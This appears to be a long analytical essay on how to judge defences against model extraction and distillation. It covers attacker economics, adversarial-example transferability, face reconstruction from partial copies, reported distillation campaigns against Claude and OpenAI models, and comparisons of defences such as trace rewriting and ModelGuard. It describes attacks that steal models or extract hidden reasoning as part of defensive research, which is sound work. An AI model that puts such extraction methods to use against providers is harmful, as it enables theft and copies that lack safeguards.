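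Suppose the target is 96% accurate and its fee is 0.1 cents per answer. A right answer earns the user 1 cent and a wrong one loses 9 cents, a difference of 10 cents, so the largest tolerable accuracy gap between the target and the copy is 0.1/10, or one percentage point. A copy with 94% accuracy is above this user's break-even point of 90% and earns 0.4 cents per answer. But the target earns 0.5 cents after the fee, so the user is better off continuing to pay for it.

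If a right answer earns only 0.2 cents and a wrong one costs 0.3, the user can tolerate an accuracy gap of 0.1/0.5, or 20 points. This user would do better with an 80% copy than with the paid service. Theft is easier to defeat when fees are lower and mistakes cost more.

The attacker can tolerate a smaller accuracy gap once the cost of running the copy is subtracted from the fee. The cost of stealing the model reduces the tolerable gap further, unless the attacker can spread that cost over many answers.

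This attacker cares about how much less accurate the copy is than the target, and that gap can be large even without a defence. If the attacker can tolerate a gap of one point and an undefended copy is already three points worse than the target, the theft fails without a defence, and a defence that lowers the copy's accuracy by another ten points doesn't change the outcome.

### Selling a rival service

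A thief who sells the copy's answers has to persuade customers to accept a less accurate service for a lower price. The customers can do the same calculation:

highest price for the copy = target's price − (v + c) · accuracy gap

Suppose the target costs customers 0.4 cents per answer. For a customer who earns 1 cent from a right answer and loses 9 cents from a wrong one, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1 cents per answer. The thief can charge this customer at most 0.2 cents per answer for a copy that is two points less accurate than the target, and nothing for a copy that is four points less accurate. If the customer earns the same 1 cent from a right answer but loses only 1 cent from a wrong one, a point is worth 0.02 cents, and the thief can charge at most 0.32 cents for the copy that is four points less accurate.

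As the stolen model's accuracy drops further, the thief first has to cut prices and then loses the customers whose mistakes cost the most. The business fails when the remaining customers won't pay enough to cover the running costs. A provider could estimate that point from its own prices and how its customers use the answers.

This assumes that customers can tell how accurate the copy is, which is harder when the product is text. Oliynyk and colleagues report that when Gudibande and colleagues trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT, the copies learned its style but were considerably less reliable on facts. Customers who judge a service by how its answers read might not notice the errors for some time, so the thief could keep selling.

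Some customers have built their software around the target's answers, including its mistakes. A thief who wants to sell them a replacement needs fidelity. An even stricter goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. A single disagreement defeats that goal, and no finite test set can prove that a copy meets it.

### Preparing an attack on the target

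An attacker can also use the copy to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Most methods for making them need access to the model's parameters, which the attacker has for the copy but not for the target. For this use, the relevant measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the target.

In the thesis, transferability often fell as accuracy rose. The table shows results without a defence for copies trained on 45,000 of the target's own training images.

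| Target | Copy | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | SimpleNet | 90.3% | 90.6% | 8.43% |
| SimpleNet | ResNet-34 | 96.3% | 92.0% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-34, trained from random values | ResNet-34 | 96.7% | 93.5% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | ResNet-34 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 1.22% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | SimpleNet | 90.1% | 90.3% | 0.78% |

The first two copies have the same target. The ResNet-34 copy is six points more accurate than the SimpleNet copy, but its transferability is 70 times lower. If a defence left an attacker with the SimpleNet copy instead of the ResNet-34 copy, the copy's measured accuracy would drop by six points, but an attacker who wanted adversarial examples would be much better off.

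All five transferability figures are low partly because Oliynyk used a strict test. It relies on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the copy's answer. For example, DeepFool might move a photograph 10 units, just far enough to cross the copy's boundary between "cat" and "dog". It chose that direction because the copy's boundary is close that way, but the target's boundary might be 25 units away, so the altered photograph fools only the copy. Moving it 30 units in the same direction would fool both models.

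Reported figures can differ widely. Black-box Dissector reports a transferability of 76.6% for a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had only 80.5% accuracy. Oliynyk lists the result but doubts that it is comparable with the thesis's own figures. Larger alterations may fool many models unrelated to the target, so they aren't automatically a better test. High transferability would then show that the alterations are strong, but would reveal little about the copy.

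A real attacker can use the largest alteration that nobody will notice, which may be small for a photograph that a person will look at but very large if only software sees the input. A provider should therefore measure transferability at that size and compare it with the transferability of examples prepared on a public model that the attacker could have downloaded. The attacker can also work out the alterations without a copy, by querying the target directly.

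How far transferability must fall depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who can test altered images on the target in private needs only one that works. If attempts succeed independently, this takes 1/t tests on average, where t is the transferability. That is 82 tests at 1.22% and 2,000 at 0.05%, which would cost 8 cents and $2 at $0.001 per query. Even the thesis's very low figures would hardly stop this attacker, unless the provider notices the tests. But an attacker who has to fool an identity check at the first attempt would fail more often than not once transferability is below 50%.

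In the thesis, any wrong answer from the target counts as a successful attack. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer, such as another person's name, will succeed less often.

Accuracy also doesn't predict how useful a copy is when the attacker has another source of information. The attack in *DeepSteal* (2021) reads some of the target's parameters out of computer memory by exploiting electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. Its CIFAR-10 copies had just over 90% accuracy, about the same as the SimpleNet copies in the thesis, but altered inputs prepared on them reduced the target's accuracy to 1–2%, nearly as low as if the attacker had known all of its parameters. The two tests used different alterations, so not all of the difference is due to the stolen parameters, but the copies' accuracy alone could not have shown which was more dangerous.

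### Recovering faces from a partial copy

Some attackers want information about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, they try to find out whether the target's training data included a particular person's record. In a model inversion attack, they try to reconstruct what a class looks like, which in a face recognition model can mean a person's face.

In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) tested whether a partly successful theft is enough for model inversion. They used Knockoff Nets to copy two small networks, one trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CelebA's faces, then applied the inversion method MiFace to the copies. MiFace starts with an image, calculates how each pixel affects the copy's probability for the chosen class, and changes the pixels to raise that probability, repeating these steps until it passes a set level.

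The same method produced similar images from the targets and from copies with fidelity of 83% and 95%. The face images showed the shape of the face and the position of the eyes and mouth. Digits had a clear shape after 500 of 10,000 queries, and facial features appeared after 10,000 of 35,000. Hackett and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use copies with a fidelity of roughly 70% or more for further attacks.

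Fidelity also did not reflect changes that affected the inversion. Two networks can give the same answers through different internal computations, and an inversion attack depends on those computations. On the face dataset, fidelity levelled off after about 25,000 queries, but the reconstructed faces kept changing. The layers of the copy and the target responded most similarly to the same images after 15,000 queries, then grew less alike while fidelity was still rising.

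The evidence that these copies leak private information is weaker than it appears. MiFace started from random faces in the CelebA experiment and from written digits in the MNIST experiment, so a reconstructed face may have eyes and a mouth in the right place because the starting image did. Hackett and colleagues also judged the images mainly by eye. A stronger test would ask people to pick the right person from a set of photographs, once with the reconstructed image and once with only the starting image. The defence would have succeeded if people chose correctly no more often with the reconstructed image.

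The experiment shows that an accuracy drop does not prove that privacy is protected. The copies were incomplete because the attacker had sent few queries, not because of a defence, but the inversion method could still use them.

Researchers often leave these purposes untested. Chakraborty and colleagues name adversarial and membership inference attacks among the attacker's aims, but they mainly measure accuracy, fidelity and watermark accuracy. They omit the detailed fidelity results because fidelity closely followed accuracy in their experiments. That is reasonable for judging a rival service, but it gives a provider no evidence about either attack.

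### A starting point for another model

Companies that sell access to language models worry most about an attacker who already has a capable model and wants to improve it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic says they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

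Some of these exchanges had little to do with copying answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic adds that distillers may use a model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A defence that rewrites Claude's reasoning might greatly reduce the accuracy of a student trained on that reasoning, but it would not change the grades or the tasks. The usual test of such defences trains a student on the teacher's text, so it would not measure whether they prevent either of these uses.

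For this attacker, the useful measure is how much the theft improves the finished model, which can also be expressed as time saved. Suppose a company's models improve by three points a month on some benchmark, and stolen data adds 12 points to the finished model. The theft saves four months. A defence that removes six of those points still leaves the company two months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. Whether the defence has made the theft useless depends on how fast the market changes.

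The US government also emphasises time and money. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory in September on Chinese distillation of American models. They name six companies and state that distillation significantly shortens their development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says Google is also concerned that competitors can reproduce frontier abilities faster and more cheaply.

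OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September 2026, describes an operation that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, this reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

Besides lost business, Anthropic fears that copies of its models will be misused. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) warns that distilled models come close to the frontier but lack equally strong safeguards, and so could help people cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. To judge a defence against this risk, the provider needs to know how well the copy performs dangerous tasks and whether it refuses them. A ten-point drop on mathematics problems doesn't measure either. Against this risk, the defence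 succeeds if the copy gives a would-be attacker no significant help beyond what other available tools give.

In February, Anthropic also argued that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because it helps foreign companies close a gap that the controls are meant to keep open. By that argument, the relevant measure is the gap between the leading American and foreign models. A copy could be too poor to sell, and its owner could still learn enough from it to narrow that gap.

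### Less stolen data is not the same as a worse copy

Anthropic and OpenAI do not report an accuracy drop for their newest defences. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that its defences cut the number of extracted reasoning tokens by a factor of 10 to 100. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

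These reductions are large, and a provider can measure them without access to the thief's model. They don't show how much worse that model becomes, but the thesis gives a rough idea because it includes results for copies of the same SimpleNet target made with different numbers of queries.

| Queries | Reduction in data | Accuracy of a SimpleNet copy | Accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-34 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
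| 45,000 | – | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| 5,000 | 89% | 72.0% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50.3% | 81.7% |

Losing 98% of the data lowered the accuracy of the SimpleNet copy by 40 points, but that of the pretrained copy by only 15. A company that already has a strong language model is more like the attacker who started with a pretrained model, so a 98% reduction may harm it less than one would expect. Both copies are image classifiers, though, and a language model may need far more varied data to learn a difficult skill.

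The thief may also make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. Extracting the same amount of reasoning takes 270 times as many attempts at a success rate of 0.2% as at 54.0%. That is probably prohibitive if each attempt risks losing the account, but less so if accounts are cheap and detection is slow.

### Case-dependent and subjective

If one user can't tolerate a drop of three points and another can tolerate 40, there may be no general threshold. Suppose the undefended copy has 96% accuracy and a defence lowers it by d points. The defence defeats users whose break-even accuracy is between 96 − d and 96, but not those whose break-even accuracy is lower. Because break-even accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, a tiny drop could defeat someone, but it would take an enormous drop to defeat every user.

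The argument correctly rules out a single threshold for all users, but each user still has one. For someone who loses 9v from a mistake and has a 96% accurate copy, the threshold is a drop of six points. People who agree on the losses should agree on that figure, even if they disagree about the ethics of model stealing or how much protection the owner deserves. The argument also depends on real attackers being as varied as hypothetical ones. If nearly all likely thieves of a particular service would use the copy in the same way, one threshold may be good enough for that service.

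Oliynyk called the size of a sufficient accuracy drop open, subjective and case-dependent. It is case-dependent because purposes, prices and the harm mistakes cause vary. It is open because the provider often doesn't know them. Neither reason makes it subjective, and research into attackers can reduce the uncertainty.

A provider with incomplete knowledge of its attackers can estimate how many of each kind it faces. Suppose that out of 100 likely attackers, 20 need a copy with at least 95% accuracy, 50 need 90%, and 30 need 80%. A defence that lowers the copy's accuracy from 96% to 93% defeats 20 of them, lowering it to 89% defeats 70, and lowering it to 79% defeats all 100. Better information could correct these estimates, but the provider would still have to decide whether defeating 70 attackers is enough.

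Owners who agree on every fact can still set different thresholds for a successful defence, because they weigh losses differently. For example, a provider might be able to afford only one of two defences. The first would save $100,000 a year in lost fees, and the second would remove a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million to a rival. The average saving is the same, so a large company might not care which it chooses, but a start-up that couldn't survive the larger loss would choose the second.

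Some losses are hard to express in money. Anthropic, for example, has to decide how much revenue and convenience to give up to make it less likely that a copy without safeguards helps somebody build a weapon. Secrecy can also matter in itself. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and that owners have no legal way to protect a model once it has leaked. An owner who cares about secrecy might regard a theft as serious even if the copy is too inaccurate to earn anything.

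The only subjective parts are therefore which attackers the owner most wants to stop and how much risk the owner will accept. The accuracy drop required for each attacker then follows from facts about use and cost.

### Does research need a convention?

Researchers could object that they need a fixed threshold anyway, because they rarely know who will use a defence and couldn't compare results if everyone chose a different standard. Other sciences manage with partly arbitrary conventions, such as calling a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

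The objection is right that comparing defences requires shared rules, but those rules only need to cover measurement. To see which of two defences lowers a copy's accuracy more, researchers have to test both on the same target, with the same attack and the same number of queries. They don't need to agree on how large a drop counts as success. A threshold can even hide how much defences differ. If success means a drop of at least 20 points, defences that cause drops of 21 and 60 points both pass, and one that causes a drop of 19 fails.

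The rules that researchers have proposed are mostly of this kind. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity on an unchanged test set in every evaluation, along with the target's accuracy. They sorted 47 papers by what the attacker knows about the data, the target's design and its outputs to find out which attacks are comparable. The largest group had at most 11 papers, and a common threshold would not have made the rest comparable.

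The thesis proposes DeepFool as the standard test of transferability because it is so sensitive to small differences between two models' boundaries. If everybody used it, researchers could rank copies fairly by how closely they reproduce the original's boundaries. But a score of 0.05% would not prove that a provider's model was safe from adversarial examples, because DeepFool makes very small alterations and an attacker has no reason to keep them so small.

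A fixed threshold is more useful when somebody has to give a yes-or-no answer, as in a contract or a count of the attacks a defence stops. Researchers could then state the purpose along with the number. "Useless to anyone who loses more than nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one" is as definite as "below 90% accuracy", and a provider can use it to check whether its likely thieves fit the description.

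## What the defence costs honest users

A drop in the substitute model's accuracy means little without the utility loss, which is how much worse the defended service is for honest users. If a provider answered every query at random, a substitute trained on those answers would learn nothing, and on a task with ten classes its accuracy could fall by more than 80 points. But customers would get the same random answers and would soon stop paying.

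Zhao and colleagues list the balance between security and utility among the common measures of a defence. They do not suggest how far a defence must lower the substitute's accuracy to justify a one-point drop in the target's.

### The least a defence must achieve

In the thesis, Oliynyk proposes a minimum test: a defence is useless if it lowers the substitute's accuracy by less than it lowers the target's. Suppose the target has 95% accuracy and the substitute 90%, and a defence reduces these to 85% and 84%. The substitute loses six points but the target loses ten, which narrows the gap between them from five points to one and makes the stolen model more competitive.

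A provider who fears misuse more than competition might still accept this result if losing six points removes a dangerous ability from the copy. If the provider competes with the thief, the defence must pass the test.

Oliynyk tuned the thesis's three defences to change about 1% of labels, and they had very little effect on the targets' accuracy. The table shows each target's accuracy without a defence and the change, in points, when a defence is added.

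| | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, trained from random values | ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.76% | 93.61% | 97.14% |
| Altered input | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Altered output | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Both | −0.34 | −0.02 | +0.15 |

The targets sometimes improved because a changed label can correct a mistake. With changes this small, almost any fall in the substitute's accuracy passes the test. The substitute lost more accuracy than the target in 22 of 45 comparisons for the strongest attacker and 17 of 45 for the weakest, or 43% of all 90 comparisons. A defence that had no effect on the substitute would pass about half the time, because accuracy varies between training runs by much more than the changes in the table.

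The test also compares the target's accuracy drop with the substitute's, which is measured less precisely. The provider doesn't retrain the target, so if a defence changes 100 of 10,000 labels, chance can shift the target's measured accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The substitute's drop could be wrong by several points.

A defence that clearly passes may still not be worth its cost. Suppose a defence lowers the substitute's accuracy by five points and the target's by one, and the target gives 10 million answers a year. The target then gives 100,000 more wrong answers a year, and if each one costs a customer 10 cents, honest users lose $10,000. If a theft would cost the provider $100,000 and has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average loss from theft is $5,000 a year. The defence would then cost more than it could save, even if it made the stolen model worthless.

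### Two margins

Ma and colleagues require the student to lose more than δ in accuracy and the teacher to lose at most ε. With these two limits, a provider can exclude a defence that takes 21 points from the student and 20 from the teacher, which would pass the minimum test. A provider can choose ε by finding out how much loss its customers would tolerate, but choosing δ requires knowledge about the attacker.

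Ma and colleagues tested their trace-rewriting defence on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table shows the accuracy of three student models.

| Student | GSM8K, original traces | GSM8K, rewritten traces | MATH, original traces | MATH, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
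| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

The largest drop, from 74.9% to 13.6%, is 61.3 percentage points, which Ma and colleagues report as a 61.3% reduction. If δ were 20 points, the defence would succeed against all three students on GSM8K but only against Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, because the two Llama students started with less than 20% accuracy on MATH and could not drop by 20 points.

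With the defence in place, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriting model, which had about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The defence therefore seems to do honest users no harm, but a provider with the larger model could have used it to answer them directly.

Ma and colleagues also ran tests without this advantage. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy fell by 0.7 points, to 88.1%, and the accuracy of the student, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 57.7% to 30.2%. When the larger model was both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the student's by 34.6. The defence is still strong in these tests, and it lowers the teacher's accuracy only slightly.

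Accuracy doesn't capture every effect on honest users, however. The most effective rewriting instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would be unclear to non-specialists. A customer who uses the service to learn mathematics needs a clear explanation as well as a correct answer. When Ma and colleagues had another language model rate the traces for readability, the average fell only from 3.96 to 3.73 out of 5. But students might rate the rewritten traces much lower, because they have read far less technical prose than a language model is trained on. The provider also has to run a second model for every answer, which adds expense and delay.

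### When the student had little to gain

Some services return more than text. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a student can learn more from all these scores than from the one token the teacher picks. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, describe a defence for teachers that reveal their scores. They measure what a student could learn from them with the conditional mutual information:

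I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

Here X is the text so far, Z is the scores, and Y is the correct next token. The quantity measures how much the scores reveal about the text beyond what the correct token reveals. It would be zero if the scores identified only the correct token.

The defence multiplies the scores by a matrix before the user sees them. Fang and colleagues could not calculate the information directly for a language model, so they trained the matrix to minimise a substitute for it:

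loss = error in predicting the correct token + λ · cos(g, g′)

The first term preserves the teacher's accuracy. In the second, g is the direction in which the original scores would move a stand-in student's parameters, and g′ is the direction in which the altered scores would move them. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and falls as they diverge. Fang and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that this reduces the information in the scores.

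On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues trained students of three sizes, each with four distillation methods. The table gives the range over the four methods, and its second column shows students that learned only from the correct solutions in the dataset.

| Student | No teacher | Undefended teacher | Defended teacher |
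|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.8–52.6% | 43.6–46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 33.2–34.4% | 29.0–29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8% | 23.4–25.8% | 17.0–19.8% |

The defence lowered the students' accuracy by 3.8 to 8.2 points, so it passes the minimum test in all 12 cases. It made theft pointless for these attackers, because each student would have been more accurate without the defended teacher. But an attacker can keep the student trained only on correct solutions, and then loses only the accuracy that the undefended teacher would have added. That loss was 1.4 to 5.0 points, and in 11 of the 12 cases it was smaller than the 3.4 points by which the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy for honest users.

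The minimum test should therefore ignore any accuracy the attacker loses below what its alternative would give. By this test, the defence fails in 11 of 12 cases. That count is uncertain because, with 500 problems, differences this small could partly be chance. An attacker without correct solutions would have a worse alternative, so the test could include more of its loss.

On GSM8K, the largest drop was 12.0 points, but Qwen2.5-3B reached 70–72% with the defended teacher, compared with 68.4% without a teacher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the drops were 1.3 to 4.0 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that small disturbances build up over a long chain of reasoning and matter less when the student mostly has to choose an option.

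### Nine defences on three tasks

DistillGuard, Jiang's comparison, measures the effect on honest users and the effect on the attacker separately for each task. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacker collected one answer to each of 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests) and trained the student on the answers as received.

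Jiang tested four ways of altering the teacher's answers. A second model paraphrased them at three strengths, or the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones. Another defence removed the reasoning and kept only the final answer, and the last cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. For each benchmark, Jiang calculated the ratio of the student's scores with and without the defence, and a second ratio for honest users:

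service quality lost = 1 − score of teacher with defence / score of teacher without it

The benchmarks were MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model rates from 1 to 10). Without a defence, the teacher scored 78.4% on MATH-500, 98.8% on HumanEval+ and 8.44 on MT-Bench. The table gives the student's scores, followed by the teacher's losses as a share of its undefended scores.

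| Defence | Student: maths | Student: code | Student: conversation | Teacher loss: maths | Teacher loss: code | Teacher loss: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – | – | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Full paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
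| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the reasoning is the only defence with a large effect on the student. It lowered the student's maths score by 36.4 points but did not lower its code score. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the logic of its solution, so a student can learn from the code without an explanation.

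The same defence lowered the teacher's maths score by 65.8 points, from 78.4% to 12.6%, so it fails the minimum test on maths. Seven of the nine defences fail that test. For example, giving 30% wrong answers lowered the teacher's score by 18 points and the student's by only 1.2. The two that pass, light and medium paraphrasing, lowered the student's score by 1.8 and 4.4 points.

Both of those drops could be chance, and so could the 3.4-point fall under the 512-token limit, which amounts to 17 problems out of 500. At an accuracy of about 66%, the margin of error for the difference between two independent measurements on 500 problems is 5.9 points. If the two students give different results on only a fifth of the problems, the margin is still 3.9 points, without counting any variation between training runs. The token limit lowered the teacher's maths accuracy by about 10 points, which is a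 substantial loss for honest users, and it may have had no effect on the student.

The protection looks even weaker given the student's scores before distillation, which were 68.4% on maths, 94.5% on code and 8.04 on conversation. Distillation from the undefended teacher slightly lowered the maths and code scores and raised the conversation score by 0.16 points, so there was almost no gain for any defence to remove. The attacker can discard the student that fell to 31.4% and use the original.

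The teacher's accuracy more likely collapsed because the software often failed to find the final answer than because the defence destroyed the reasoning, which is Jiang's explanation. The defence deletes the reasoning after the teacher has finished, so a correct final answer should still be correct. The software searched for signs such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, and a worked solution can contain many equals signs. A provider with a better way of finding the answer could probably remove the reasoning and lose much less accuracy.

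If the software often picked the wrong text, the student also learned from wrong answers, which might explain some of its drop in accuracy. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because students that Ma and colleagues trained on final answers alone reached only 4–6% on GSM8K. Even if the software extracted every answer correctly, honest users would lose the explanation, which may be what they are paying for.

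### Can one average express success?

Jiang also averages each ratio over the three benchmarks, which hides large differences between them. With the reasoning removed, the student kept 46% of its maths score, 103% of its code score and 94% of its conversation score, an average of 81%. A defence that took 19% from every score would have the same average but, unlike removing the reasoning, would harm a thief who wants a programming assistant. The teacher's average loss is 31%, but customers who ask for maths lose 84% and those who want conversation lose 2%.

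A weighted average can estimate the effect on a thief who sells a general service. If 10% of the thief's customers want maths, 60% want code and 30% want conversation, the student keeps about 95% of its quality, so removing the reasoning hardly harms the thief's business. If all the customers wanted maths, the student would keep 46%. The same defence can therefore succeed against a thief who sells maths tutoring but fail against one who sells a programming assistant.

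Even a correctly weighted average across tasks isn't enough to show that the defence has succeeded, because the thief can stop offering the tasks the copy does badly. A copy that has lost its maths ability can still be an excellent programming assistant. A provider that wants to protect several abilities should therefore apply the margins to each task and count the defence as successful only for the tasks on which it meets them. An average is more suitable if the copy is worth having only when it does everything well, but in that case a single failed task could make it useless.

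### Comparing defences at equal cost

Two defences are hard to compare if one lowers the substitute's accuracy by five points and the target's by one, while the other lowers them by ten and three. The second might be better, or it might be the same kind of defence at a higher setting. Comparing them at the same utility loss, as Wang and colleagues do in their theory, avoids this problem.

Experiments often compare defences that affect honest users to different degrees. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes a defence for graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. On MUTAG, a set of chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.5% to 60.3%, while the best competing defence left it at 71.2%. The new defence had a utility loss below 2% and added about 7% to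 the response time. The competing defences had larger utility losses, so in this case the new one was better at both hindering the copy and preserving utility.

The figures for MUTAG are rough, however, because it contains only 188 compounds. A 2% loss would mean fewer than four more compounds misclassified, even if the researchers had tested on all of them. About two thirds of the compounds cause mutations, so a model that always predicted "causes mutations" would be more accurate than the defended copy.

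*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compares image-classifier defences under a common limit on utility loss. A defence may not change the top label, and its changes to the class probabilities in any one answer may total at most 1.0, out of a possible 2.0. Tang and colleagues ran 12 attacks against each defence and recorded the most accurate substitute. They could not hold Adaptive Misinformation or the label-only defence to the limit, but reported how far each exceeded it.

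ModelGuard's strongest defence, ModelGuard-S, replaces similar answers with a single one. It keeps a list of earlier answers for each top label. If a new answer is within the permitted distance of any on the list, the user gets the first such answer. Otherwise, the user gets the true answer, which joins the list. An attacker cannot recover the original probabilities because many different sets of probabilities lead to the same answer. ModelGuard-W instead calculates a misleading answer within the same limits.

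The table shows results for the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011, where the target had 82.2% accuracy, and for CIFAR-10, where it had 93.7%.

| Defence | Largest change to an answer, birds | Best substitute, birds | Best substitute, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3% | 87.9% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 1.04 | 71.4% | 86.6% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 1.00 | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 1.88 | 71.6% | 87.1% |
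| Rounding to one decimal place | 1.00 | 66.3% | 87.4% |
| Top label only | 1.99 | 53.3% | 86.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 1.00 | 67.7% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 1.00 | 55.6% | 85.4% |

At about the same permitted distortion, Reverse Sigmoid and Prediction Poisoning gave almost no protection on the bird photographs, while ModelGuard-S lowered the best substitute's accuracy by 15.7 points. On CIFAR-10, ModelGuard-S lowered it by only 2.5 points.

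Adaptive Misinformation fails the minimum test on the bird photographs. It lowered the target's accuracy from 82.2% to 81.2%, but the best substitute was slightly more accurate than without a defence. The other defences in the table never change the top label, so customers who use only that label lose no utility.

A defence that stays within the limits can still do a lot of harm to customers who use the probabilities. For example, it could change the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. The top label stays the same and the changes add up to only 0.96, but a clear answer now looks like a near tie. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would send this one unnecessarily.

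The best defence also depends on whether customers need the probabilities. If they don't, returning only the top label does them no harm and gives slightly better protection than ModelGuard-S on the bird photographs. If they do, ModelGuard-S is the better choice, because a label-only service withholds what they are paying for. Tang and colleagues assumed that customers do use the probabilities, for instance to recognise inputs the model was not built for.

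The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reproduces the CIFAR-10 comparison and adds QUEEN, a newer defence. The best substitute against QUEEN had 84.2% accuracy, 3.6 points below the best substitute for the undefended model and the largest drop in the comparison. But the survey gives only the substitutes' accuracy, not how much QUEEN changed the model's answers, so a reader cannot check whether it changed them as much as the other defences did.

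The survey recommends that researchers report full trade-off curves, including utility loss and computation, instead of results at a single setting. A provider could then find the largest loss its customers would accept and see which defence lowers the substitute's accuracy most at that loss. The best defence at a loss of half a point might not be the best at three points. The curves should also include a service that gives random wrong answers at the same utility loss, to show whether each defence lowers the substitute's accuracy more than random mistakes do.

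## How strong an attacker the drop was measured against

Every accuracy drop is measured against a particular attacker, who has a set number of queries, some data and a method of training the substitute model. The same defence may lower another attacker's accuracy by far more or far less. A defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attacker, so a provider needs to know which attacker a reported drop refers to.

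### A drop or a delay

A substitute usually becomes more accurate as the attacker sends more queries. A defence lowers the learning curve, which plots the substitute's accuracy against the number of queries. The vertical gap between the curves with and without the defence is the accuracy drop at a given number of queries. The horizontal gap is the delay, or how many more queries the attacker needs to reach a given accuracy when the target is defended.

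The following figures are invented.

| Queries | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 40,000 | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| 80,000 | 87% | 85% | 72% |

B works against an attacker who needs 80% accuracy, while A only delays that attacker a little and adds a small expense. A researcher who tested only 10,000 queries would prefer A, because at that budget A causes a drop of 20 points and B a drop of only 8. But an attacker facing A gets back to 70% by sending another 10,000 queries, which cost $10 at $0.001 each and take five days if the service accepts 2,000 a day. B keeps the substitute at 72% even with 80,000 queries.

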